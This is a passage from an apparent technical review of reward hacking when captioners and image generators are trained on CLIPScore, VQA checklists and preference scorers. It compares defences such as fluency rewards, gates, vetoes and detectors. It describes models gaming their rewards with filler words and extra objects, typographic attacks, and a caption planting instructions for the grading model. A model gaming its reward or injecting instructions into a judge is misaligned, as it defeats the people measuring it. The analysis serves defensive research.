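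| Captioner | Different words used | Retrieval at rank 1 (%) | Repetition rate (%) | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIDEr | 753 | 26.6 | 3.6 | 127.7 |
| After simple fine-tuning | 1,458 | 30.6 | 3.2 | 118.7 |
| After weighted fine-tuning | 1,776 | 32.5 | 2.6 | 103.1 |

Raters also found the captions from weighted fine-tuning more distinctive than the original captioner's, giving them an average score of 3.34, where 3 meant equally informative. Correctness and fluency hardly changed, so weighted fine-tuning added detail without the broken text that CLIPScore training causes.

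These results are for captioners trained on CIDEr, so they don't show how well the repair works after training on CLIPScore. It might help with meaningless endings, because human captions normally stop after a phrase such as "a red brick building", and retraining on them would train the output layer to stop there instead of adding "motion stance". But 25 epochs of CLIPScore training may also have changed the part of the network that the repair leaves fixed, and a new output layer can't fully correct that. For example, if the network confuses broccoli with pasta, the repaired caption may contain the same error in more fluent wording.

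Like early stopping, the repair leaves the reward unchanged, so filler would probably return if someone resumed training on CLIPScore. The order of the steps therefore matters. Captioners are normally fine-tuned on human captions before reinforcement learning, and this did not prevent the collapse. Fine-tuning afterwards at least makes human captions the last influence on the captioner's style.

### Longer captions and larger models

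The captioners in these experiments were small networks trained on COCO. Sarto et al. and Moratelli et al., for example, used three encoder layers and three decoder layers. The results don't show whether a multimodal language model would collapse in the same way when trained on CLIPScore. Such a model has learned from far more text and initially gives nonsense a very low probability, so it might take longer to start producing meaningless endings. Without a penalty or a fluency reward, however, CLIPScore would still favour them once they appeared.

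The defences described above would also need changes for the longer captions that these models write. CIDEr in particular stops being useful as a fluency reward. Sarto and colleagues show a fluent description of a surfer riding a wave, written in the style of a language model, that gets a CIDEr score of 0.0, while a short COCO-style caption for the same picture gets 166.4. Adding CIDEr to the reward would therefore push a model away from detailed prose about as strongly as from gibberish. Human captions in the longer style could reduce the problem, but people would need to write them first.

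The grammar head and the retrained scorers may also leave the end of a long caption unscored. Sarto and colleagues note that CLIP's text encoder often truncates the long captions of modern generators. Words beyond the cut-off affect neither the similarity to the image nor any grammar score computed from the same text vector, so a model could fill the rest of its caption with repetition or false statements without lowering its reward. To prevent this, one could split a long caption into sentences and score each one, or judge fluency with a language model that reads the whole text.

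## Combining similarity with visual question answering checks

A fluency reward depends only on the text, so it can't detect false statements about the picture. In a visual question answering (VQA) check, a model answers questions about the picture, and the answers are turned into a reward that can, in principle, detect such statements. Most experiments with VQA checks involve training image generators.

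### From answers to a score

The simplest version needs only one question. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, insert the whole prompt t into a question q(t), "Does this figure show …?", and use the probability of "yes" as the score for an image v:

$$\text{VQAScore}(v,t) = P(\text{Yes} \mid v,\, q(t)).$$

Other methods break the prompt into many small questions. *TIFA* (2023) generates N multiple-choice questions whose answers follow from the prompt, lets a VQA model answer them from the picture, and scores the share of correct answers:

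$$\text{TIFA}(v,t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[A_i^{\text{VQA}} = A_i\big].$$

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023) uses yes/no questions that depend on one another. For example, "Is the moon over the cow?" makes sense only if the picture has both a moon and a cow. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, build a reward with the same structure. If either object is missing, their code counts the relation question as "no" without asking it.

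The table uses invented scores for "the moon is over the cow", a prompt that Lin and colleagues use as an example.

| Image | CLIPScore | Moon? | Cow? | Moon over cow? | Share of "yes" | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon above a cow | 0.75 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Cow leaping over a large moon | 0.80 | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Cow under an empty sky | 0.65 | no | yes | no | 0.33 | 0.05 |

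CLIPScore penalises the missing moon, but it favours the picture of the cow above the moon because the moon there is bigger and clearer. In the checklist, only the relation question distinguishes the first two pictures, while VQAScore has to detect the error from the whole sentence.

*DEPICT* (2026) combines the two approaches by adding VQAScore's question to a set of smaller ones. It answers each smaller question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt. The same model gives all the answers, so the method can't correct that model's visual errors.

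### Are questions harder to fool than similarities?

On existing images, they usually are. Lin and colleagues used Winoground, a benchmark in which each item has two images and two captions that are hard to tell apart. The group score is the share of items for which a scorer picks the right caption for both images and the right image for both captions. The last column shows how well each scorer separates images that people accepted as matching their prompts from images they rejected, where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation.

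| Scorer | Winoground group score (%) | DrawBench separation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.7 | 50 |
| CLIPScore | 7.8 | 49.1 |
| PickScore | 6.8 | 72.3 |
| *Davidsonian Scene Graph* with LLaVA-1.5 | 15.5 | 78.8 |
| VQAScore with LLaVA-1.5 | 29.8 | 82.2 |
| VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | 46.0 | 85.3 |
| People | 85.5 | |

It may seem odd that CLIPScore does worse than guessing on Winoground. Suppose a scorer gives every caption c a fixed amount $a_c$ and every image i a fixed amount $b_i$, and adds them. Then

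$$s(c_1,i_1)+s(c_2,i_2) = s(c_1,i_2)+s(c_2,i_1),$$

so the two correct pairs can't both score higher than the two wrong ones, and the group score is zero. CLIPScore's result suggests that its scores on these items are mostly of this kind, with little sensitivity to how the caption and the image fit together. For the simpler items about spatial relations, its group score was 8.5%, compared with 47.6% for VQAScore with LLaVA-1.5.

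Splitting the prompt into questions didn't help on Winoground, partly because the questions were unclear. For a prompt about one person talking angrily on the phone while another sits happily, *Davidsonian Scene Graph* generated questions such as "is the someone talking angrily?". LLaVA-1.5 also answered "yes" to 80% of this method's questions whose correct answer was "no". If a reward counts "yes" answers from such a model, it gives credit for most errors. The probability of "yes" is a safer reward, because it only has to be lower for a wrong image than for a right one.

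None of these images came from a generator trained against the scorer, so the premise still needs to be tested under optimisation. CLIPScore's good results on ordinary captions have the same limitation.

### Adding the check or using it as a gate

Let S be the similarity score and Q the result of the VQA check. One can add them or let the check decide whether the similarity score counts at all:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = S + \lambda Q, \qquad R_{\text{gate}} = \begin{cases} S & \text{if } Q \text{ passes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

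In the invented example, the cow above the moon gains 0.05 in CLIPScore but fails a third of the checklist, so the wrong picture gets the higher sum if λ is below 0.15. Longer checklists make this problem worse. Ban and colleagues' prompts have about 18 questions on average. At that length, one wrong relation lowers Q by only 1/18, so λ would have to exceed 0.9 for the correct picture to score higher.

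If a gate withholds the reward whenever an image fails a check, a high CLIPScore can't make up for a failure. But the gate depends heavily on accurate answers. If a VQA model answers each of 18 questions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, about 60% of perfect images will fail at least one check and get no reward.

A gate can also leave the generator with nothing to learn from. If 5% of images pass, about 66% of groups of eight contain no passing image. All eight rewards are then zero, so GRPO has no differences to reinforce. A sum would still rank these images, but if they all fail the same questions, the ranking depends only on CLIPScore, which the check was supposed to correct. Gates therefore work best with a few reliable questions about failures that are not too common, and sums are more practical for long checklists.

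### T2I-R1 and the problem with a VQA reward alone

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, averaged several rewards to train the generator Janus-Pro, partly to keep it from exploiting any single one. Their VQA reward turns each object and its attribute into a short question. For "a red dog and a yellow cat", the questions are "a red dog?" and "a yellow cat?". With K questions, the reward is

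$$R_{\text{VQA}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{P_{\text{yes}}^i}{P_{\text{yes}}^i+P_{\text{no}}^i}.$$

These questions don't cover where the dog and the cat are in relation to each other. Jiang and colleagues check that with the object detector and ORM, the fine-tuned model that judges the image against the whole prompt. The table shows scores on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether images match their prompts, and the results of a human study of visual quality.

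| Training reward | Colour | Texture | Spatial relations | Complex prompts | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.494 | 0.206 | 0.356 | |
| HPS | 0.813 | 0.731 | 0.238 | 0.390 | |
| Detector | 0.742 | 0.649 | 0.304 | 0.387 | |
| VQA | 0.817 | 0.731 | 0.297 | 0.405 | 0.218 |
| ORM | 0.782 | 0.701 | 0.330 | 0.396 | 1.775 |
| HPS, detector | 0.821 | 0.744 | 0.319 | 0.401 | 1.942 |
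| HPS, detector, VQA | 0.813 | 0.724 | 0.338 | 0.399 | 2.063 |
| All four | 0.760 | 0.690 | 0.280 | 0.392 | |

Training with the VQA reward alone gave the best score on complex prompts but by far the worst visual quality, which the benchmark did not reflect. The four quality scores add up to 6, which suggests that people ranked four images and gave them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If so, the images from VQA training came last in at least 78% of the rankings.

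Adding the VQA reward to HPS and the detector changed much less. Spatial relations and visual quality improved slightly, while colour and texture got slightly worse. Adding ORM as a fourth reward lowered every benchmark score in the table, so Jiang and colleagues left it out of their final model. The experiment supports using VQA as part of a reward, but most of the protection against ugly images seems to have come from HPS and the detector.

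Ban and colleagues had a similar result with a different generator, FLUX.2-dev. When the only training reward was the share of questions that a VQA model answered with "yes", the images lost detail and sometimes the requested style or scenery. An automatic judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose them over the original generator's images in only 36.6% of comparisons.

### CLIP, a realism check and a KL penalty together

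In *AR-GRPO*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a reward closer to CLIPScore. It gave equal weight to a CLIP score, HPSv2, MANIQA's image-quality score and a realism rating from Qwen2.5-VL. They trained the generator LlamaGen on this reward, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1.

The reward kept rising, but the generator performed worse later in training. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, so they evaluated the checkpoint from step 300. The combined defences did not prevent exploitation in this run. They may have delayed it, but testing that would require an equally long run without them.

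The realism check had mixed effects at that checkpoint. On GenEval, accuracy was 0.324 with the check and 0.260 without it, compared with 0.306 before training. On DrawBench, though, the run without the check scored slightly better on visual defects and human preference. This is hard to explain, because the check was for realism but improved accuracy on GenEval, which does not measure realism. Repeated runs would help rule out chance.

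### Asking about artifacts

ArtifactReward, from Hong and colleagues, targets the distorted shapes that none of their earlier rewards prevented. It asks Qwen2.5-VL whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the normalised probability of "no":

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

An automatic search using about 200 example images produced the wording of the question, starting from a short question about unrealistic artifacts. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. On the 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 pairs and the flawed one higher in 39. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 68% for the next best scorer, though this figure could be too optimistic if the search used some of the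 same images.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to their existing rewards, and GPT-4o rated the results on the WISE benchmark. Each table cell gives the rating without ArtifactReward, followed by the rating with it.

| Other rewards | Generator size | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 1 billion | 0.296 → 0.300 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 |
| HPS | 7 billion | 0.416 → 0.426 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
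| HPS, detector | 1 billion | 0.319 → 0.334 | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 |
| HPS, detector | 7 billion | 0.478 → 0.478 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |
| T2I-R1 | 1 billion | 0.337 → 0.344 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 |
| T2I-R1 | 7 billion | 0.466 → 0.495 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 |

Realism rose in every row and aesthetics fell. Hong and colleagues think this drop occurred because the images no longer had exaggerated colours. When HPS was the only reward, those colours were part of the exploitation, so a lower aesthetic rating may mean the check worked.

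The gains in realism are large and occur with every set of rewards, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the reward and the judge are both multimodal language models assessing realism, and they may miss the same defects. A comparison by human judges would be more convincing, especially because GPT-4o gave higher realism ratings to some HPS-trained images that Hong and colleagues considered distorted.

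The question also leaves a loophole: ArtifactReward doesn't use the prompt, so an empty white picture could score very well. HPS and the detector discourage such pictures, but a simple scene with few places for errors might still gain more from ArtifactReward than it loses from the other two. Prompt consistency did not fall noticeably in any row of the table, so this doesn't seem to have been a major problem.

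### A reward with several layers of checks

Ban and colleagues added the most extensive checks to a preference scorer. They trained FLUX.2-dev with either PickScore or their own Arena scorer, which was trained on about 5 million human votes. With a preference scorer alone, the reward kept rising while the images' agreement with the prompt fell below the original generator's and kept falling. They then added three kinds of checks.

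A **faithfulness** checklist covers everything the prompt requests. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 182,000 questions for 10,000 prompts, and Qwen3.6 answered them during training.

Adding visual question answering checks to the similarity reward brought back missing content but encouraged extra objects, which make a requested item easier to recognise. For example, when one prompt described toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

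A **constraint** checklist covers what should be absent, such as scenery or decoration that the prompt did not request. When Ban and colleagues applied it to every prompt, it removed harmless background details and turned one background plain white. They therefore restricted it to prompts that leave little room for additions. An automatic classifier identifies these prompts, and it agreed with human judgments on 89.5% of the 400 prompts checked.

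**Detectors** target known exploits. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the best generator trained with the first two checks and found two recurring patterns. Some images contained garbled or unrequested text, such as meaningless letters on a napkin, and others drifted to a photographic style when the prompt requested another style, such as a storybook illustration. One detector uses Qwen3.6 to check whether the text is garbled. The other compares the image with one from the original generator to determine which looks more photographic. This second detector is a bit like a KL penalty that applies only to photographic style.

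The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which automatic judges preferred the trained generator to the original. The first number in each cell is from Gemini 3.5 Flash and the second from GPT-5.4.

| Reward | With PickScore | With the Arena scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 46.1 / 51.7 | 50.7 / 41.7 |
| Preference, faithfulness | 57.7 / 53.7 | 58.9 / 55.7 |
| The same, with the constraint on all prompts | 52.0 / 49.9 | 60.5 / 55.6 |
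| The same, with the constraint on strict prompts only | 58.1 / 61.1 | 64.2 / 56.1 |
| The row above, with detectors added to the sum | 41.9 / 41.1 | 52.6 / 47.3 |
| The row above, with detectors as a veto instead | 57.1 / 58.5 | 63.5 / 56.7 |

The faithfulness questions clearly improved results in most comparisons. The detectors worked much better as a veto than in the sum, but did not improve the win rate over the version without detectors.

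Rare failures may explain part of the gap between the veto and the sum. Ban and colleagues scale each reward by its standard deviation across the batch. If they did the same for a detector and it flagged 10% of images, a flagged image would lose 3.3 points relative to a clean one. If it flagged 1%, a flagged image would lose about 10 points. An ordinary difference in preference is about 1 point on this scale, so the detector would overwhelm the other rewards when the exploit had become rare.

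The veto avoids this. With z for the normalised preference score and v equal to 1 for a flagged image and 0 otherwise, the new score is

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0).$$

If a detector flags an image with a preference score of 1.5, the score drops to 0, while a flagged image at −0.5 keeps its score. Clean images get no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward by making images look even less like the exploit. But the veto is mild because zero is the batch average, and a flagged image can still rank above clean images with below-average preference scores. The generator can also keep the full preference score if it learns to produce exploits that the detector misses.

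The win rates warrant caution. For each run, Ban and colleagues published the best of five checkpoints, chosen by the Gemini judge on the same 1,000 prompts. This tends to inflate the scores and hides any later decline. They also used only one random seed. Other Gemini models had written the checklists, so GPT-5.4 is the more independent judge.

The comparison also includes an existing training recipe that combines CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 throughout, and adds an object detector and a text reader in separate stages. Its images won only 29.0% of comparisons according to Gemini and 39.6% according to GPT-5.4. The training methods differ too much to attribute this to CLIPScore alone, but the result gives little support to the idea that combining three CLIP-based scores makes each one harder to hack.

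The best evidence for the full approach comes from blind human votes on Arena, a public website for comparing models. The original FLUX.2-dev had a rating of 1,133. The version with faithfulness and constraint checks reached 1,190, and the final version reached 1,202. The final version's 69-point lead over the original corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. These votes support combining preference with checks, but they don't show the separate effect of the detectors, because the version trained with the veto was not tested on its own.

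### Where questions can be fooled

Using a model that can answer questions doesn't rule out typographic attacks. In Black and colleagues' work, pictures of turtles with "sixx" written above them fooled a vision-language model. Ban and colleagues' text detector might miss such an attack, because it looks for garbled or repeated text, and a neatly written "COW" on a picture without a cow is neither. One could test for this weakness directly by adding the names of missing objects to images and measuring how much the probability of "yes" rises.

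LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP-FlanT5 both get their image features from CLIP. Combining either with CLIPScore adds a language model that can handle relations, but both scores may be wrong for an image that CLIP's encoder misrepresents. The overlap is only partial, because the VQA models use features from many parts of the image while CLIPScore uses a single vector. Ban and colleagues' Arena scorer also overlaps with the model that answers the checklists, since both are built on Qwen3.6, so PickScore may provide a more independent check.

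**Missing questions.** Checklists taken from a prompt's wording can also reward the wrong thing. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) studies figurative prompts. If a prompt calls a lawyer "a shark in the courtroom", a literal checklist would include "Is there a shark?" and reward an image of an actual shark. The paper's questions test whether the intended subject is visible, the figurative object is absent, the scene is plausible, and the scene conveys the intended meaning. People checked these questions, whereas Ban and colleagues list the lack of manual checks on their faithfulness questions as a limitation.

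A checklist with three yes/no questions can give only four scores, so many images in a group will be tied. Once every image in the group passes all three, the check gives no training signal, and any other reward in the sum determines the direction of the update. Answer probabilities rarely tie exactly, but once they are all close to 1, GRPO magnifies the tiny differences between them, as it does with similarity scores, because it divides by the spread within the group. Ban and colleagues largely avoid this by dividing by the spread across the whole batch instead.

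Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO methods describes two other responses to groups with similar rewards. SuperFlow generates more images for prompts whose rewards vary and fewer for those whose rewards barely differ. VGPO adds a term based on the absolute reward, so the advantage does not vanish when all the images in a group score about the same. This term keeps training going, but it would also keep rewarding a group in which every image fools the VQA model equally well.

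### Question-answering rewards for captions

For a captioner, one can reverse the procedure. People or a model first write questions about the image with known answers. A language model that can't see the image then tries to answer them from the caption c, and the reward is the share it gets right:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer}(Q_i,c)=A_i\big].$$

Such a reward could catch false statements that a grammar reward misses. In the earlier example of a dog beside a plate, asking what food is on the plate would directly lower the reward for the caption that mentions pasta.

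The question-answering reward also has gaps, which follow from its formula. It does not penalise a false statement that no question covers. It favours long captions because they can answer more questions, so a captioner could learn to write an exhaustive list. It also would not penalise filler such as "motion stance ear stance" as long as the language model could still find the answers. A question-answering reward therefore still needs a fluency reward or a KL penalty, and probably a limit on length.

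Some questions are also easy to answer without a caption. With four options, random guessing gives 25% accuracy, and a language model can do much better on questions such as "What colour is the grass?". One can measure this by giving the model an empty caption, then remove the questions it still answers correctly. A caption may also contain instructions to the language model, such as to pick the first option. Shuffling the options for each caption removes the benefit of this instruction.

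As with images, one could add this reward to CLIPScore or use it as a gate. A gate would withhold the CLIPScore reward from a caption that gives a wrong answer to an important question, such as how many people are in the picture. It should probably be more lenient when the answer is missing, because otherwise short, accurate captions would fail.

### Does patching prevent exploitation or move it?

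In Ban and colleagues' work, each fix was followed by a new problem. Faithfulness questions restored missing content but encouraged extra objects. The constraint checklist removed those objects but flattened backgrounds until the team restricted the checklist. Garbled text and photographic drift were among the remaining failures. When the team applied the approach to another generator, Ideogram 4, training damaged its ability to write text in images, so they added a text-reading reward.

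The generator trained without the two detectors clearly lost to the original on 204 of 1,000 prompts, and the one trained with them clearly lost on 234. The two generators shared only 92 of these losses, so 112 losses disappeared with the detectors and 142 new ones appeared.

Some of this may be exploitation moving elsewhere. The wins changed too, and clean text accounts for 9% of them with the detectors and 3% without. But two runs with the same reward and different random seeds would also lose on different prompts, and there is no such pair of runs for comparison. Ban and colleagues don't classify the 142 new losses, so it isn't known how many involve a new exploit.

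They improved the overall result by averaging the weights of the two generators, which raised the Gemini win rate to 62.6% with PickScore and 66.0% with the Arena scorer. The averaged generator won 56% of comparisons on prompts that only the generator without detectors had lost, and 40% on prompts that only the generator with detectors had lost. Averaging is a useful compromise, but it may bring back some garbled text and photographic drift because it mixes the generator trained without detectors back in.

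Patching could still make exploitation easier to control, even if it never finds every exploit. The KL penalty coefficient needed to keep an exploit rare is proportional to the exploit's score advantage, by the earlier formula. Suppose a scorer has three exploits with score advantages of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference model. Suppressing the largest requires a coefficient of about 0.022. If checks remove the two largest, about 0.005 is enough, and the generator can learn more freely. This works only if the checks don't create new exploits with larger advantages. A faithfulness checklist might do so if the generator can satisfy many questions by adding obvious objects.

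A better experiment would repeat the audit after every patch. Researchers would train each version with several seeds for the same number of steps and have people classify its failures without knowing which version produced them. They would then add a check for the most common new failure. Patching is reducing exploitation if the total number of serious failures falls with each round, but it is only replacing one kind of exploitation with another if the total stays about the same while the categories change.
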